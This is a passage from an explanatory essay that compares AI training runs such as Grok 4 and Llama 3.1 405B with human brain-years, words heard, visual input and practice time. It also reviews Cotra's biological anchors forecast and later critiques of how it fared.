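Grok 4's total also depends on whether we count the computation its chips performed or their full capacity. Epoch estimates that training took 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to one H100 running for 28,000 years. An H100's rated speed is close to the central estimate for the brain, so Grok 4 comes to about 28,000 brain-years by capacity, compared with 16,000 by computation performed. The ratio implies that the chips averaged 57% of their rated speed, higher than the 30 to 50% typical of large runs. Either the estimate of computation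 or the estimate of chip-hours is somewhat off, or xAI did part of the training in lower-precision arithmetic, which the chips do faster.

The gap between the two ways of counting may grow because developers now put more of their training into reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts at a problem and training strengthens the successful ones. Producing these attempts keeps the chips less busy than learning from existing text does. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes in its cost estimates that chips run at 15 to 35% of their rated speed in ordinary training and considerably less in reinforcement learning.

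Capacity better measures a run's cost, since a developer pays for a chip-hour whether or not the chip is busy. Operations performed make more sense for comparison with a brain, because the brain estimate doesn't allow for hardware that sits idle two thirds of the time.

### Adding up successive runs

If one run equals 16,000 years, all the runs so far might seem likely to equal vastly more. But when each run is several times larger than the last, the earlier ones add little. Suppose the largest run grows by a factor r every year, and call the latest one L. The run from a year before is L/r, the one before that L/r², and so on:

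L + L/r + L/r² + … = L × r/(r − 1)

Epoch AI recommends summarizing recent growth as 4 to 5 times a year. At r = 4.5, the sum is 4.5/3.5, or about 1.3 times the latest run. The record runs from all previous years add up to less than a third of the latest one.

The result isn't very sensitive to r unless growth is slow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that Epoch's 90% interval for growth between 2022 and 2024 ran from 1.5 to 11.8 times a year. The sum would be 3 times the latest run if r were 1.5, and 1.1 times if r were 11.8.

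In Epoch's data, the largest training runs of each year up to 2025 add up to about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, or 1.2 times Grok 4 alone. This is close to what the formula predicts, although growth was far from smooth. The largest run of 2024 was smaller than the largest of 2023, and Grok 4 was 13 times the size of the largest run of 2024.

The latest run makes up most of this sum only because the sum includes one run per year. All the models in Epoch's table add up to about 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP, which is 57,000 brain-years, or 3.6 times Grok 4's compute. That total includes some double counting, because the table counts an earlier model's full compute again for some models built on it. The total also leaves out models with no compute estimate, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which Epoch thinks probably used more than 10^25 FLOP.

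The number of very large runs is also rising quickly. Extrapolating from current trends, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. Together, their training would take at least 95,000 brain-years of computation, or six times the amount used to train Grok 4.

### Experiments and failed runs

These totals cover only final training runs. They leave out the computation developers use beforehand to try out ideas on smaller models, generate training data and train models they never release.

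Denain and Wu estimated that final runs took 9.6% of research and development spending on compute at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, also Chinese. If operations were proportional to spending, total research and development operations would be about ten times those of the final runs at OpenAI, eight times at Z.ai and four times at MiniMax. The true multiples are probably lower because, as Denain and Wu point out, experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, with more failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so a dollar spent on them buys fewer operations.

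The shares are rough. OpenAI's total of about $5 billion for 2024 comes from press reports on documents for investors, which included projections for the end of the year. Epoch AI had to guess over how many years OpenAI spread some of its research costs, and assumed two. For the cost of GPT-4.5's final run, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 an hour each. The low values together give $130 million, and the high ones give $1.2 billion. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo family of models, it would be about 12%, similar to the other two.

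Still, three companies of very different sizes used most of their R&D compute for work other than final training runs. If xAI divided its compute as OpenAI did, developing Grok 4 could have taken as much as 160,000 brain-years of computation.

Lee estimates that one Microsoft data centre could do 23 GPT-4-sized training runs a month. That is 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP a month, nearly enough to train Grok 4. Companies also use their chips to run finished models for customers. Epoch AI estimates that at OpenAI in 2025, this took about as much compute as all research and training.

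Whether to include the experiments depends on the comparison. They are part of the computation used to develop a model. But a person's 32 years also leave out, for example, the brain time of parents, teachers, and everyone who worked out what the teachers teach, so comparing the final run with one life at least leaves out preparation on both sides.

### A training run and all of humanity

Eight billion brains at 10^15 FLOP/s perform 8 × 10^24 FLOP every second. Grok 4's training therefore equals about a minute of all human brain activity:

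5 × 10^26 FLOP ÷ (8 × 10^24 FLOP/s) ≈ 63 seconds

16,000 years is a little over 8 billion minutes, or about one minute for each person alive. GPT-4's training comes to 2.5 seconds per person, and all the runs in Epoch's table together come to less than four minutes.

At the central estimate of the brain's computation, Grok 4's training run equals about a minute of brain activity across all of humanity. It equals an hour and three quarters if each brain performs 10^13 FLOP/s, and about half a second at 10^17. Matching one day of humanity's brain activity at the central estimate would take a training run about 1,400 times the size of Grok 4's.

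## What changes if experience is counted in words, images or practice time?

The result can change by a factor of millions, and a model that is ahead of a person in one unit can be behind in another. A small experiment shows how this happens. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, trained small language models on 24 million words of recorded English conversation with children, roughly all the language a three-year-old has heard. By words, then, each model had about three years of experience. Each had 124 million parameters and went through the text (about 47 million tokens) 20 times, so the 6ND formula gives:

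6 × (1.24 × 10^8) × (4.7 × 10^7) × 20 ≈ 7 × 10^17 FLOP

At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain does that much computation in 12 minutes.

Even the three-year figure depends on counting each sentence once. If all 20 passes count, the model processed 480 million words, or 60 years of listening at the same pace. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on about as much text as a child hears, doesn't count repeats. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), its organisers Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues doubt that people go over their experience the way a model does, but point to evidence that the brain replays some of it.

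### Words heard and words read

Researchers estimate how many words children hear by recording samples of home life and extrapolating. Warstadt and colleagues use a range of 2 to 7 million words a year, including overheard speech. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) cites the study behind that range for about 13,000 words a day, or 19 million in the first four years. In *Growing Up in a Digital World*, recordings of 84 children's homes averaged 17,267 adult words a day, or 6.3 million a year. Individual homes ranged from about 4,000 to about 34,000 words a day.

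Five million words a year is a reasonable middle value. Frank's three-year-old, who hears 8 million a year, lives in a fairly talkative home. Counting only speech addressed to the child would lower the total. *Cognitive Science in the era of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) assumes that such speech makes up a little under two thirds of what children hear, and warns that its estimates should be taken with "a large grain of salt".

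In July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters that anyone can download. Meta reported that the main training run used 15.6 trillion tokens of text, or about 11.7 trillion words.

- Hearing: 11.7 × 10^12 words ÷ 5 × 10^6 words a year ≈ 2.3 million years
- Reading day and night at 250 words a minute: 11.7 × 10^12 words ÷ 1.3 × 10^8 words a year ≈ 89,000 years

The BabyLM range of 2 to 7 million words a year would put the hearing figure anywhere from 1.7 to 5.9 million years.

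The two results differ by a factor of 26 because the reading figure assumes an adult who reads without ever stopping, while the hearing figure uses what children actually hear, and for most of the day nobody is talking. *Cognitive Science in the era of Artificial Intelligence* estimates that a word takes 0.4 seconds to say. At that rate, 5 million words take 23 days, which spread over a year is about an hour and a half of speech a day. The hearing figure is therefore the better measure of how much more language a model has had than a person. The reading figure is useful for estimating how long a person would need to get through the same text.

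Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates that a literate 20-year-old has heard and read at most roughly 400 million words, assuming two or three books a week for much of their reading life. Llama's training text contains 29,000 times as many words. Frank estimates that a 20-year-old who grew up around little speech and never learned to read may have heard only 30 million.

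Modern language models get so many more words than children do that the exact count for children hardly matters. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) gives 10^7 to 10^8 words for a child's early development and 10^12 to 10^13 for modern language models, which is between ten thousand and a million times as many.

The conversion from tokens to words is approximate. Ordinary English averages three quarters of a word per token, but the child speech in Frank's experiment came to only about half a word per token. Llama's training data also includes computer code, which has no obvious word count. Still, an error of a factor of two or three here is small compared with the other differences.

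### Why words give a larger number than computation

Llama's training took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or 1,200 years of brain activity at the central estimate. Reading its training text would take a person 74 times as long, because a brain does much more computation per word than the model does.

- Training: 6 × 405 billion parameters ÷ 0.75 words per token ≈ 3.2 × 10^12 FLOP per word
- A brain reading 250 words a minute: 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.24 seconds ≈ 2.4 × 10^14 FLOP per word

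Dividing the second number by the first gives 74 again. The two conversions would agree only for a model with about 30 trillion active parameters, and for anything smaller, counting words makes training look longer than counting computation does. (With a lower brain estimate, the model size at which they agree falls in proportion.)

The choice of unit can also change which of two models counts as more experienced. Qwen3-235B-A22B, a mixture-of-experts model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025, uses 22 billion parameters for each token and trained on 36 trillion tokens. By the 6ND formula, its training took 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or 150 brain-years. That is an eighth of Llama's total, although Qwen3 processed 2.3 times as many tokens.

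### Bytes through the eyes

People don't learn only from language. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that a small child has already taken in more data through the eyes than a language model gets from text. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he gives these figures (a byte is eight bits, about enough to store one letter):

- Text: 10^13 tokens at about 2 bytes each make 2 × 10^13 bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day.
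- Vision: a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 20 million bytes a second. 16,000 × 3,600 × 2 × 10^7 ≈ 10^15 bytes.

On these figures, the child's total is about 50 times the model's. The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the rate of 20 million bytes a second, and LeCun has used much lower rates elsewhere. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes him putting the optic nerve at about one million bytes a second and a large model's training text at 10^14 bytes. He rounds the child's total to 10^14 as well and calls it a tie. Without the rounding, the child's total is 5.8 × 10^13 bytes, a little over half the model's. TeamDay's *Yann LeCun on AMI, World Models, and Why LLMs Aren't Enough* has a version that uses two million bytes a second, which makes the child's total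 very slightly larger than the model's.

The lower rates fit the biological evidence better. In 2006, Kristin Koch and colleagues recorded signals from the retinas of guinea pigs and extrapolated to about 10 million bits a second for a human eye, or 1.25 million bytes. So LeCun can defensibly claim that a four-year-old has received about as many bytes through the eyes as a large language model has through text. The child took in that data in four years, while a person would need 400,000 years to read the text, according to The Next Web's article *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*.

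Bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, though. A child looking at a wall for a minute receives tens of millions of bytes, but nearly all of them repeat what was in the first glance. Fridman made a similar objection in the interview, saying that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may contain far more information than a byte of vision. LeCun answered that the physical world is much richer than anything language can express, and that most human knowledge comes from interacting with it.

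Even if that is true, LeCun's own research gives a reason to doubt the byte count. He has spent years on systems that learn from video, and says that training them to predict every missing pixel failed. When a camera pans across a room, for example, the earlier frames don't determine the texture of the carpet. His alternative, JEPA, predicts an abstract summary of the scene and ignores detail that can't be predicted. If a good learner discards most of the bytes it receives, counting them is a poor way to measure how much it learns. Children blind from birth also learn to talk and reason, without any of the visual bytes in the calculation.

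Estimates of how much information people consciously attend to or learn are far smaller. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, mentions perhaps 40 bits a second or less for conscious attention, and a 1986 estimate by the psychologist Thomas Landauer that people may learn only about a gigabit (10^9 bits) in a lifetime. At 40 bits a second, a four-year-old's 16,000 waking hours come to about 290 million bytes. LeCun's original text total is 70,000 times larger, so the model now has far more data than the child, whereas in the original comparison the child had 50 times more.

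This version is unfair in the other direction, because it filters the child's input but counts all of the model's training text, and a model doesn't keep everything it trains on either. Llama's 405 billion parameters, stored at the usual 16 bits each, take up 6.5 × 10^12 bits, several times less than even a well-compressed copy of its training text. That is about 6,500 times Landauer's rough estimate of one gigabit for what a person retains from a lifetime of learning. The model's figure is an upper limit, because it assumes that every bit of every parameter stores something learned. Still, comparing storage with storage puts the model well ahead of the person.

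### Years of practice

For programs that learn inside a simulator, experience can be counted directly in years of simulated time. In 2018, OpenAI was training OpenAI Five, a system for the team video game Dota 2, by having it play against itself. It played about 180 years of games every day, or 900 if each of the five players on a team is counted separately. By April 2019, when it beat the reigning world champions, it had played about 45,000 years of games in ten months. Google's DeepMind reported in 2019 that each agent in AlphaStar, its system for the strategy game StarCraft II, had played for up to 200 years in two weeks.

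A professional who plays eight hours a day for a decade gets about 3.3 years of actual play. OpenAI Five had more than 13,000 times as much. Yet OpenAI reported only about 770 petaflop/s-days of training, which equals just over two years of a brain's computation at the central estimate of one petaflop/s. OpenAI Five's network was tiny compared with a brain, so each second of play took little computation.

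OpenAI accumulated the 45,000 years by running huge numbers of games in parallel and using all of them to adjust a single set of parameters. A person can't practice this way. The method works for Dota because the game is already software, so a computer can run as many copies as its hardware allows. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think AI that is supposed to do nearly all human work faces a serious obstacle, because many skills take people years of trial and error. Somebody would have to find a way to simulate the situations in which people learn those skills, or to learn from many of them in parallel. They give a 40% chance that AI will be able to learn faster than people by 2043, assuming that the basic algorithms exist.

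In a more recent and much smaller example from robotics, the chip maker Nvidia said in March 2025 that it had used simulation to generate 780,000 example movements for training GR00T N1, a model that controls humanoid robots. Nvidia said the movements were equivalent to 6,500 hours of human demonstration, or nine months without a break, and took 11 hours to produce. That is about 600 times real-time speed, compared with an average of more than 50,000 times for OpenAI Five. These hours are also closer to watching than to practice, because the model learns by copying the examples.

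Reinforcement learning for language models has no natural measure of practice time. Suppose a model writes a million attempts at programming problems, each 10,000 tokens long. A person would need half an hour to read one attempt, so the practice amounts to 57 years of reading. If each problem would take a programmer four hours to solve, it amounts to 456 years of programming. Both figures are valid, so a figure for "years of practice" means little here without the method used to convert attempts into time.

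### Experience as stored time

Some people take totals like these as a reason to think of AI as stored time rather than intelligence. On this view, a trained model is valuable because it holds an enormous amount of processed experience that people can draw on. Someone who learns chess from a strong program, or writes with a language model, benefits from centuries of play or reading without living through them. Proponents argue that human teaching can't do the same, because a teacher passes on conclusions but not the raw experience behind them.

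This does capture the value of knowledge, which the word "intelligence" leaves out. A model can be useful because it has read the manual for an obscure machine, even if it isn't clever.

Years of this kind don't add up the way calendar years do. A town of 10,000 people who all live in much the same way for a century doesn't produce a million years of distinct experience. People who favour the stored-time view accept that repetition calls for a large discount, but nobody has a good method for calculating it. The same discount should apply to web pages that copy each other and to the hundreds of millions of Dota games that make up 45,000 years. Without it, processing the same paragraph over and over could count as a thousand years of experience for a model.

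### One model in each unit

The table below converts Llama 3.1 405B's main training run into human years. The last four rows use a waking year of 4,000 hours, in line with LeCun's 16,000 hours by age four, and a text size of 5.2 × 10^13 bytes, calculated from his later figure of 10^14 bytes for 30 trillion tokens. The conscious attention row has the mismatch described above, because it compares a person's filtered input with the model's unfiltered text. Llama has no entry for simulated practice because this run trained it only to predict text.

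| Unit | One human year | Llama 3.1 405B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computation, at 10^15 FLOP/s | 3.16 × 10^22 FLOP | 1,200 years |
| Words a child hears | 5 million words | 2.3 million years |
| Words read day and night | 130 million words | 89,000 years |
| Visual input at 20 million bytes a second | 2.9 × 10^14 bytes | 2 months |
| Visual input at 1 million bytes a second | 1.4 × 10^13 bytes | 3.6 years |
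| Conscious attention at 40 bits a second | 7.2 × 10^7 bytes | 720,000 years |
| Simulated practice | 4,000 hours of play | No equivalent |

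## Does more than a lifetime of computation buy more than a lifetime of learning?

At the central brain estimate, training Llama 3.1 405B took as much computation as about 38 human lifetimes, yet the model couldn't do most of the work an adult can learn to do. To turn the conversion into a forecast anyway, one has to argue roughly like this:

- A human brain gets from birth to competent adulthood on about 10^24 FLOP.
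- So at least one way of learning reaches human level on 10^24 FLOP.
- A machine that learned as efficiently would also need about 10^24 FLOP.

The last step is conditional. It doesn't establish when such a machine might be built or how far current methods are from the brain's efficiency.

### How Cotra used the lifetime figure

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra made this argument one of six "biological anchors" in a draft report for Open Philanthropy. She wanted to know when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would make the world economy grow about ten times faster. In an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra said that earlier forecasters such as Kurzweil had expected human-level AI once a computer as powerful as a brain was cheap. That leaves out the cost of finding the program for the computer to run.

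Each anchor is a guess at that cost for a developer using the algorithms of 2020. Epoch AI's summary of the report gives these medians and weights:

| Anchor | What training has to match | Median FLOP | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | One brain growing up | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A roughly brain-sized network, with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
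| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Genome | A model with the brain's speed but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. The horizon is how long a model has to act before it gets feedback on whether it did well. A language model gets feedback after every word, while a StarCraft program may have to finish a ten-minute game first. The longer the horizon, the more computation it takes to get each piece of feedback.

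The lifetime anchor's median is 10,000 times the 10^24 FLOP in the argument above. Cotra first multiplied that figure by about 1,000, then ruled out the lowest values, which raised the median by another factor of ten. She chose the first factor partly because the things people design tend to be less efficient than their biological counterparts. Eyes, for instance, are more compact than cameras and take less energy to make. She told Filan that the comparison depends on the measure, since solar panels convert sunlight better than leaves do but cost far more to manufacture.

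Even so, she thought the anchor was probably too low. Machine learning models had always needed longer than people to learn a task, and she didn't see what would change that soon. She also made a rough market argument that if transformative AI cost only a million dollars to train, somebody would very likely have trained it already, whereas if it cost $30 billion, the fact that nobody had would not be evidence either way. She had estimated that 10^24 FLOP cost about $10 million in 2019.

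### What happened at 10^24 FLOP

Google's language model FLAN 137B passed 10^24 FLOP of training compute in September 2021, and Google's PaLM used about 2.5 × 10^24 the following year. Neither came close to an adult's range of abilities, so 10^24 FLOP wasn't enough to match one with the methods of the early 2020s.

That doesn't rule out a better method that needs only 10^24 FLOP. The brain is such a method if the estimate of its computation is right, but that estimate may be too low. At the top of Carlsmith's range, no known training run exceeded a human lifetime of computation until 2025, and on Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' estimates, none has yet.

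Cotra's adjusted figure of 10^28 is harder to score, because it assumes 2020 algorithms and algorithms have improved since. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reports that she expected them to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and that the real figure was about 3. Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, so in 2020 terms:

- at 1.3 times a year: 5 × 10^26 × 1.3^5 ≈ 2 × 10^27 FLOP, below her median
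- at 3 times a year: 5 × 10^26 × 3^5 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP, twelve times her median

At the faster rate, Grok 4's training compute exceeded the adjusted anchor, but the model did not transform the economy. This is only weak evidence against the anchor, because the uncertainty in the brain estimate alone is much larger than a factor of twelve.

### Did evolution do part of the training?

A newborn's brain isn't a blank network. Evolution shaped its layout, its drives and its way of learning, so a lifetime's 10^24 FLOP may be only the last stage of a much longer training process. Cotra's evolution anchor puts a number on the earlier stages. She assumed about 10^21 ancestors alive at any time, with the average one having the nervous system of a nematode (a tiny worm). At 10^4 FLOP/s each, for about 10^16 seconds, the total is:

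10^21 × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

The Effective Altruism Forum post *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* puts the upper limit somewhat lower, at 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 in two estimates based on energy use.

It isn't clear that neural computation is the right thing to count. The worms used their neurons to find food. Their brains improved through natural selection, which depended only on whether each animal survived and reproduced. An animal's heart and gut affected that too, so there's no special reason to count only its neurons. Counting the chemistry of every organism would raise the total by many more orders of magnitude.

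The size of the genome is a better guide to what evolution contributed. The human genome holds a few billion bits. Llama's parameters take up roughly a thousand times more, and a brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. The genome is therefore too small to hold an adult's knowledge, or even a starting strength for each synapse, but it could hold some instincts and a very good learning procedure.

If that is what evolution did, someone would have to find a comparable learning procedure for a machine to catch up, but they wouldn't have to repeat evolution's 10^41 FLOP to find it. Cotra's genome anchor is an intermediate case, in which developers have to search for the procedure but can do so far more efficiently than evolution did. She gave it a low weight because few people were building models that way and the attempts she looked at hadn't worked well.

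### Do brains have a better learning algorithm?

Both of Cotra's objections to the lifetime anchor depend on future machines learning roughly as today's do. If the brain uses a very different algorithm, which people could understand but haven't yet worked out, the inefficiency of current models is weak evidence of how much computation that algorithm would need. The market argument would also fail, because no company could have paid for a training run with an algorithm that nobody had.

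The factor of 1,000 becomes doubtful too. Carlsmith estimated how fast a computer would have to be to do the brain's work, so his figure already measures the computer's operations. Adding a penalty for human engineering could count the same inefficiency twice. The right factor might even be below one. Some circuits of a few dozen neurons only produce a steady rhythm. Simulating every cell takes a lot of arithmetic, but a programmer who knows what the circuit is for can replace it with a sine function. On these assumptions, training a human-level system could plausibly cost less than $10 million.

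But this argument depends almost entirely on its assumptions. The algorithm might be a complicated mix of special-purpose parts that nobody can work out just by thinking about it. Even if it is simple, larger versions of today's models might reach human level before anyone finds it.

Some evidence also suggests that people don't have a special way of learning that other animals lack. The human brain has the same main parts as other mammals' brains and looks much like a scaled-up primate brain, and human ancestors had little evolutionary time to develop a new design. This evidence doesn't settle whether mammals in general learn by a better method than today's neural networks.

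### Are models learning too much?

According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the best language models had more general knowledge than any living person by early 2023. A model learns chemistry, case law and dozens of languages in a single training run, which is more than a person learns with 10^24 FLOP over a lifetime. Perhaps a model that learned only what one person knows would need much less computation.

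The small models that Frank trained on about as much speech as a child hears didn't show the accelerating word learning that children do. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because each model was trained with only as much computation as a brain performs in 12 minutes.

A fairer test would spend a lifetime of computation on a lifetime of language. Frank's upper figure for a 20-year-old is 400 million words, or about 5.3 × 10^8 tokens. Using the 6ND formula, a model that reads them once and uses 10^24 FLOP needs:

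N = 10^24 ÷ (6 × 5.3 × 10^8) ≈ 3 × 10^14 parameters

That is nearly 800 times Llama's parameter count, and about the number of synapses in a brain. A language model uses its computation to run a much smaller network than the brain's over much more language, though the brain also processes everything else a person sees and does.

No publicly known model has close to 3 × 10^14 parameters. Scaling laws for current models predict that a model that size would perform badly if trained on so little text, because beyond some point extra parameters can't make up for missing data. Developers probably couldn't cut the breadth of training without making models less capable, because with present methods models become capable in large part by training on far more text than any person could read.

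### Few examples or many copies

People can learn from few examples. A teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars have logged millions. But each teenager has to learn from scratch, whereas copies of a neural network can pool their experience, as OpenAI Five's did, because training can average the adjustments calculated from many examples.

Cotra told Filan that with 100 million data points to learn from, it often works best to process them in parallel batches of 100,000 and adjust the model only 1,000 times. AlphaStar's training used about 10^23 FLOP in 14 days. At that rate, 10^24 FLOP would take 140 days. A system that learned as efficiently as a brain could get through 30 years of experience in that time, if its algorithm could run in parallel as well as AlphaStar's did.

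Suppose ten copies of an eight-year-old's brain each spent an hour on something different, such as reading about trucks, watching a baking programme or building a sandcastle. It is uncertain whether a brain-like algorithm would allow a single brain to then have all ten hours of learning, with nothing lost. The fact that no animal does this isn't evidence either way, because animals can't copy or merge their brains, so evolution never had a reason to favour algorithms that allow it.

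Parallel learning has limits. Some things have to be learned in order, such as multiplication before advanced algebra, and nobody knows how much of a 30-year education could happen in parallel. Merging copies also gets harder as they become more different. Averaging adjustments made from the same starting point is routine, but if one copy has spent a year working as an accountant and another as a therapist, merging them may not produce one that is good at both jobs.

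Models need many examples, and pooling them lets developers meet that need with more hardware instead of more years. Pooling helps much less with a skill that people learn from one long project at one company, since there may be no other examples to pool.

### The 100,000-fold figure

MacAskill and Moorhouse write in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that language models seem to learn "very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than humans", measured by computation. They get this by dividing an assumed 10^29 FLOP for training GPT-6 by Cotra's 10^24 FLOP for a human lifetime.

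The calculation assumes that GPT-6 would be as capable as a person and that training compute would keep growing at its historical rate. GPT-4's training used about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-2's, or a factor of 100 per generation. At that rate, training GPT-6 would take about 2 × 10^29 operations.

The GPT-6 that OpenAI released in September 2026 appears to have used far less training compute than the assumed 10^29 FLOP. OpenAI hasn't published the figure for GPT-6 Astra, but Infobae's account of the hardware implies between 2 × 10^26 and 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, so the assumed figure is roughly 80 to 400 times higher. If training compute grew by a factor of 4.5 each year from GPT-4's level, runs wouldn't reach 10^29 FLOP until late 2028.

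People disagree about whether Astra is as capable as a person. If it is, the same division gives only about a 230- to 1,300-fold gap. If it isn't, the division doesn't measure human-level learning, and the 100,000-fold gap remains a guess about a model that nobody has trained. The brain estimate is also uncertain. Over Carlsmith's range, a 10^29 FLOP run would imply anywhere from a 1,000-fold to a 10-million-fold gap.

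MacAskill and Moorhouse use the figure to estimate how far algorithms could improve if AI systems took over improving them. A factor of 100,000 is about 17 doublings. They suggest treating progress as equally likely to stop after any number of doublings up to that limit, which would put the expected gain at about eight doublings, or a factor of 300.

They also doubt that the brain is the upper limit. Brains can't reuse one set of connections in many places, as artificial networks do. Brains also look "drastically undertrained" by the ratio of data to parameters that suits language models, which would call for about 10,000 times more data than a lifetime provides.

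This last figure depends heavily on what counts as a piece of data. If each synapse is a parameter, 10^14 synapses would need 2 × 10^15 data points, at 20 data points per parameter.

- If a lifetime provides 200 data points a second, the shortfall is 10,000.
- Counting only Frank's 400 million words, it is about 4 million.
- Counting each of the roughly 10^7 bits a second that come through the eyes, a lifetime provides 10^16, and there is no shortfall at all.

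If brains are undertrained, it is probably because people can't live for thousands of lifetimes. A huge network would then be a way to get the most from scarce experience. A developer with plentiful data and expensive chips would have no reason to copy that design.

### Perhaps there is no large gap

A contrary view, set out in 2022, is that animals and machines get about the same ability from the same computation. On this model, general ability depends mainly on operations per second multiplied by time spent learning. It counts about 100 operations per synapse per second, which puts a human lifetime at 10^25, ten times the figure above. A selection from its list shows the pattern:

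| System | Operations while learning | What it could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *C. elegans* (roundworm) | 10^11 | Simple worm behaviour |
| Honey bee | 10^17 | Navigation and foraging |
| AlexNet | 5 × 10^17 | Image recognition |
| Cat | 2 × 10^21 | Hunting and play |
| Raven | 2 × 10^22 | Tool use and planning |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 | Many language tasks |
| Chinchilla | 6 × 10^23 | Many language tasks |
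| Language areas of the human brain | 10^24 | Human language |
| Whole human brain | 10^25 | General intelligence |
| Ethereum mining, 2018 to 2022 | 5 × 10^28 | Nothing |

On this account, GPT-3 and Chinchilla were fluent because they had nearly as much computation as the parts of the brain that handle language. It explains human intelligence without a special human algorithm, as the result of a large brain, a long childhood and language, which gives each person a condensed version of what earlier generations learned. The resulting forecast was that human-level AI would arrive between 2026 and 2032, with a 75% chance by 2032.

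The Ethereum row shows that computation alone isn't enough for learning. That network performed far more operations than any brain but learned nothing, because it wasn't a learning system. The model therefore applies only to systems with good learning algorithms and a suitable amount of data, both of which are in dispute.

Ranking the systems also takes judgement. The full list places VPT, a program that learned Minecraft from videos, a little above a raven. Its proponent first claimed that VPT played as well as expert humans, then narrowed the claim to crafting diamond tools after an organiser of a Minecraft AI competition objected. Other readers doubted that VPT was as capable as a cat, which can learn tricks and cope with a much more varied world.

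Later AI models are a harder test of whether ability closely follows computation. By this count, GPT-4 used two human lifetimes of computation and Grok 4 used 50, so both should have matched people in every area, but neither did. One can defend the theory by saying that computation limits ability and that software takes a few years to catch up. That is reasonable, but it again implies a gap in algorithms, though one smaller than a factor of 100,000.

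### Why Cotra's forecast came out late

Cotra's report put the median date for transformative AI at about 2050, with roughly an 8% chance before 2030. By 2026 many forecasters expected it much sooner, and a dispute began over what had gone wrong with the forecast.

Astral Codex Ten attributes most of the error in Cotra's forecast to one input, the improvement of algorithms. Alexander cites John Crox's comparison of forecasts with later data. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. Growth in spending and the falling price of computation were close to what she had assumed.

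Cotra's main source on algorithms was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7 times a year. She assumed a slower halving, every two to three years, because she thought a transformative task would be harder to optimise for than a narrow benchmark. Alexander argues that the benchmark was a poor guide because AlexNet's performance was an easy target and progress on hard tasks has been faster. Cotra had written in her report that she spent the least time on the part about algorithms.

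A simplified version of her calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and the medium-horizon anchor requires 3 × 10^34 FLOP, 10^11 times as much.

- At 3.6 times a year, that takes 20 years and gives 2040. (Cotra's own date was later because she expected growth to slow.)
- At 10.7 times a year, it takes 11 years and gives 2031.

Making the target 1,000 times larger or smaller moves the date by about five years at the slower growth rate and three at the faster one, whereas the error in the growth rate moved it by nine years.

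Alexander also argues that the stranger anchors did little harm. He says the highest and lowest roughly cancel, and that keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. His critics think this concedes too much. Averaging guesses helps when each is a noisy measurement of the same thing, or a possibility that somebody has good reason to consider. If the nematode count has no bearing on how much computation AI needs, it cancels another bad guess only by luck. Its inclusion also suggests that the remaining guesses may have been chosen no better.

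Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who attacked the report at the time, had expected new methods to make such calculations obsolete. Alexander replies that this hasn't happened. Critics point out that the report didn't account for models that improve their answers by reasoning for longer. Alexander thinks the effect was too small to explain an error of this size. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with Cotra at Open Philanthropy, had already defended the method more modestly in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for setting limits on timelines.

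The brain supplied the compute target needed to turn a growth rate into a date, but nothing so far has tested whether that target is right. If algorithms improved 3 times a year for six years, the highest estimate for GPT-6 Astra would be equivalent to about 10^30 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is above the lifetime anchor's median of 10^28 and below every other anchor's median. If human-level AI arrives before training runs reach the equivalent of 10^32 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, the medians of all the anchors except the lifetime anchor, which Cotra gave a weight of 5%, will have been too high.

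## How fast are the largest training runs growing, and how long can that last?

The largest training runs have grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010. Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that power, chips and data would probably allow this to continue until 2030. One run could then use 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 400 times as much as Grok 4. Part of the growth is likely to end before then. Developers have published too little since early 2025 to show whether the trend still holds.

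### Fitting the trend

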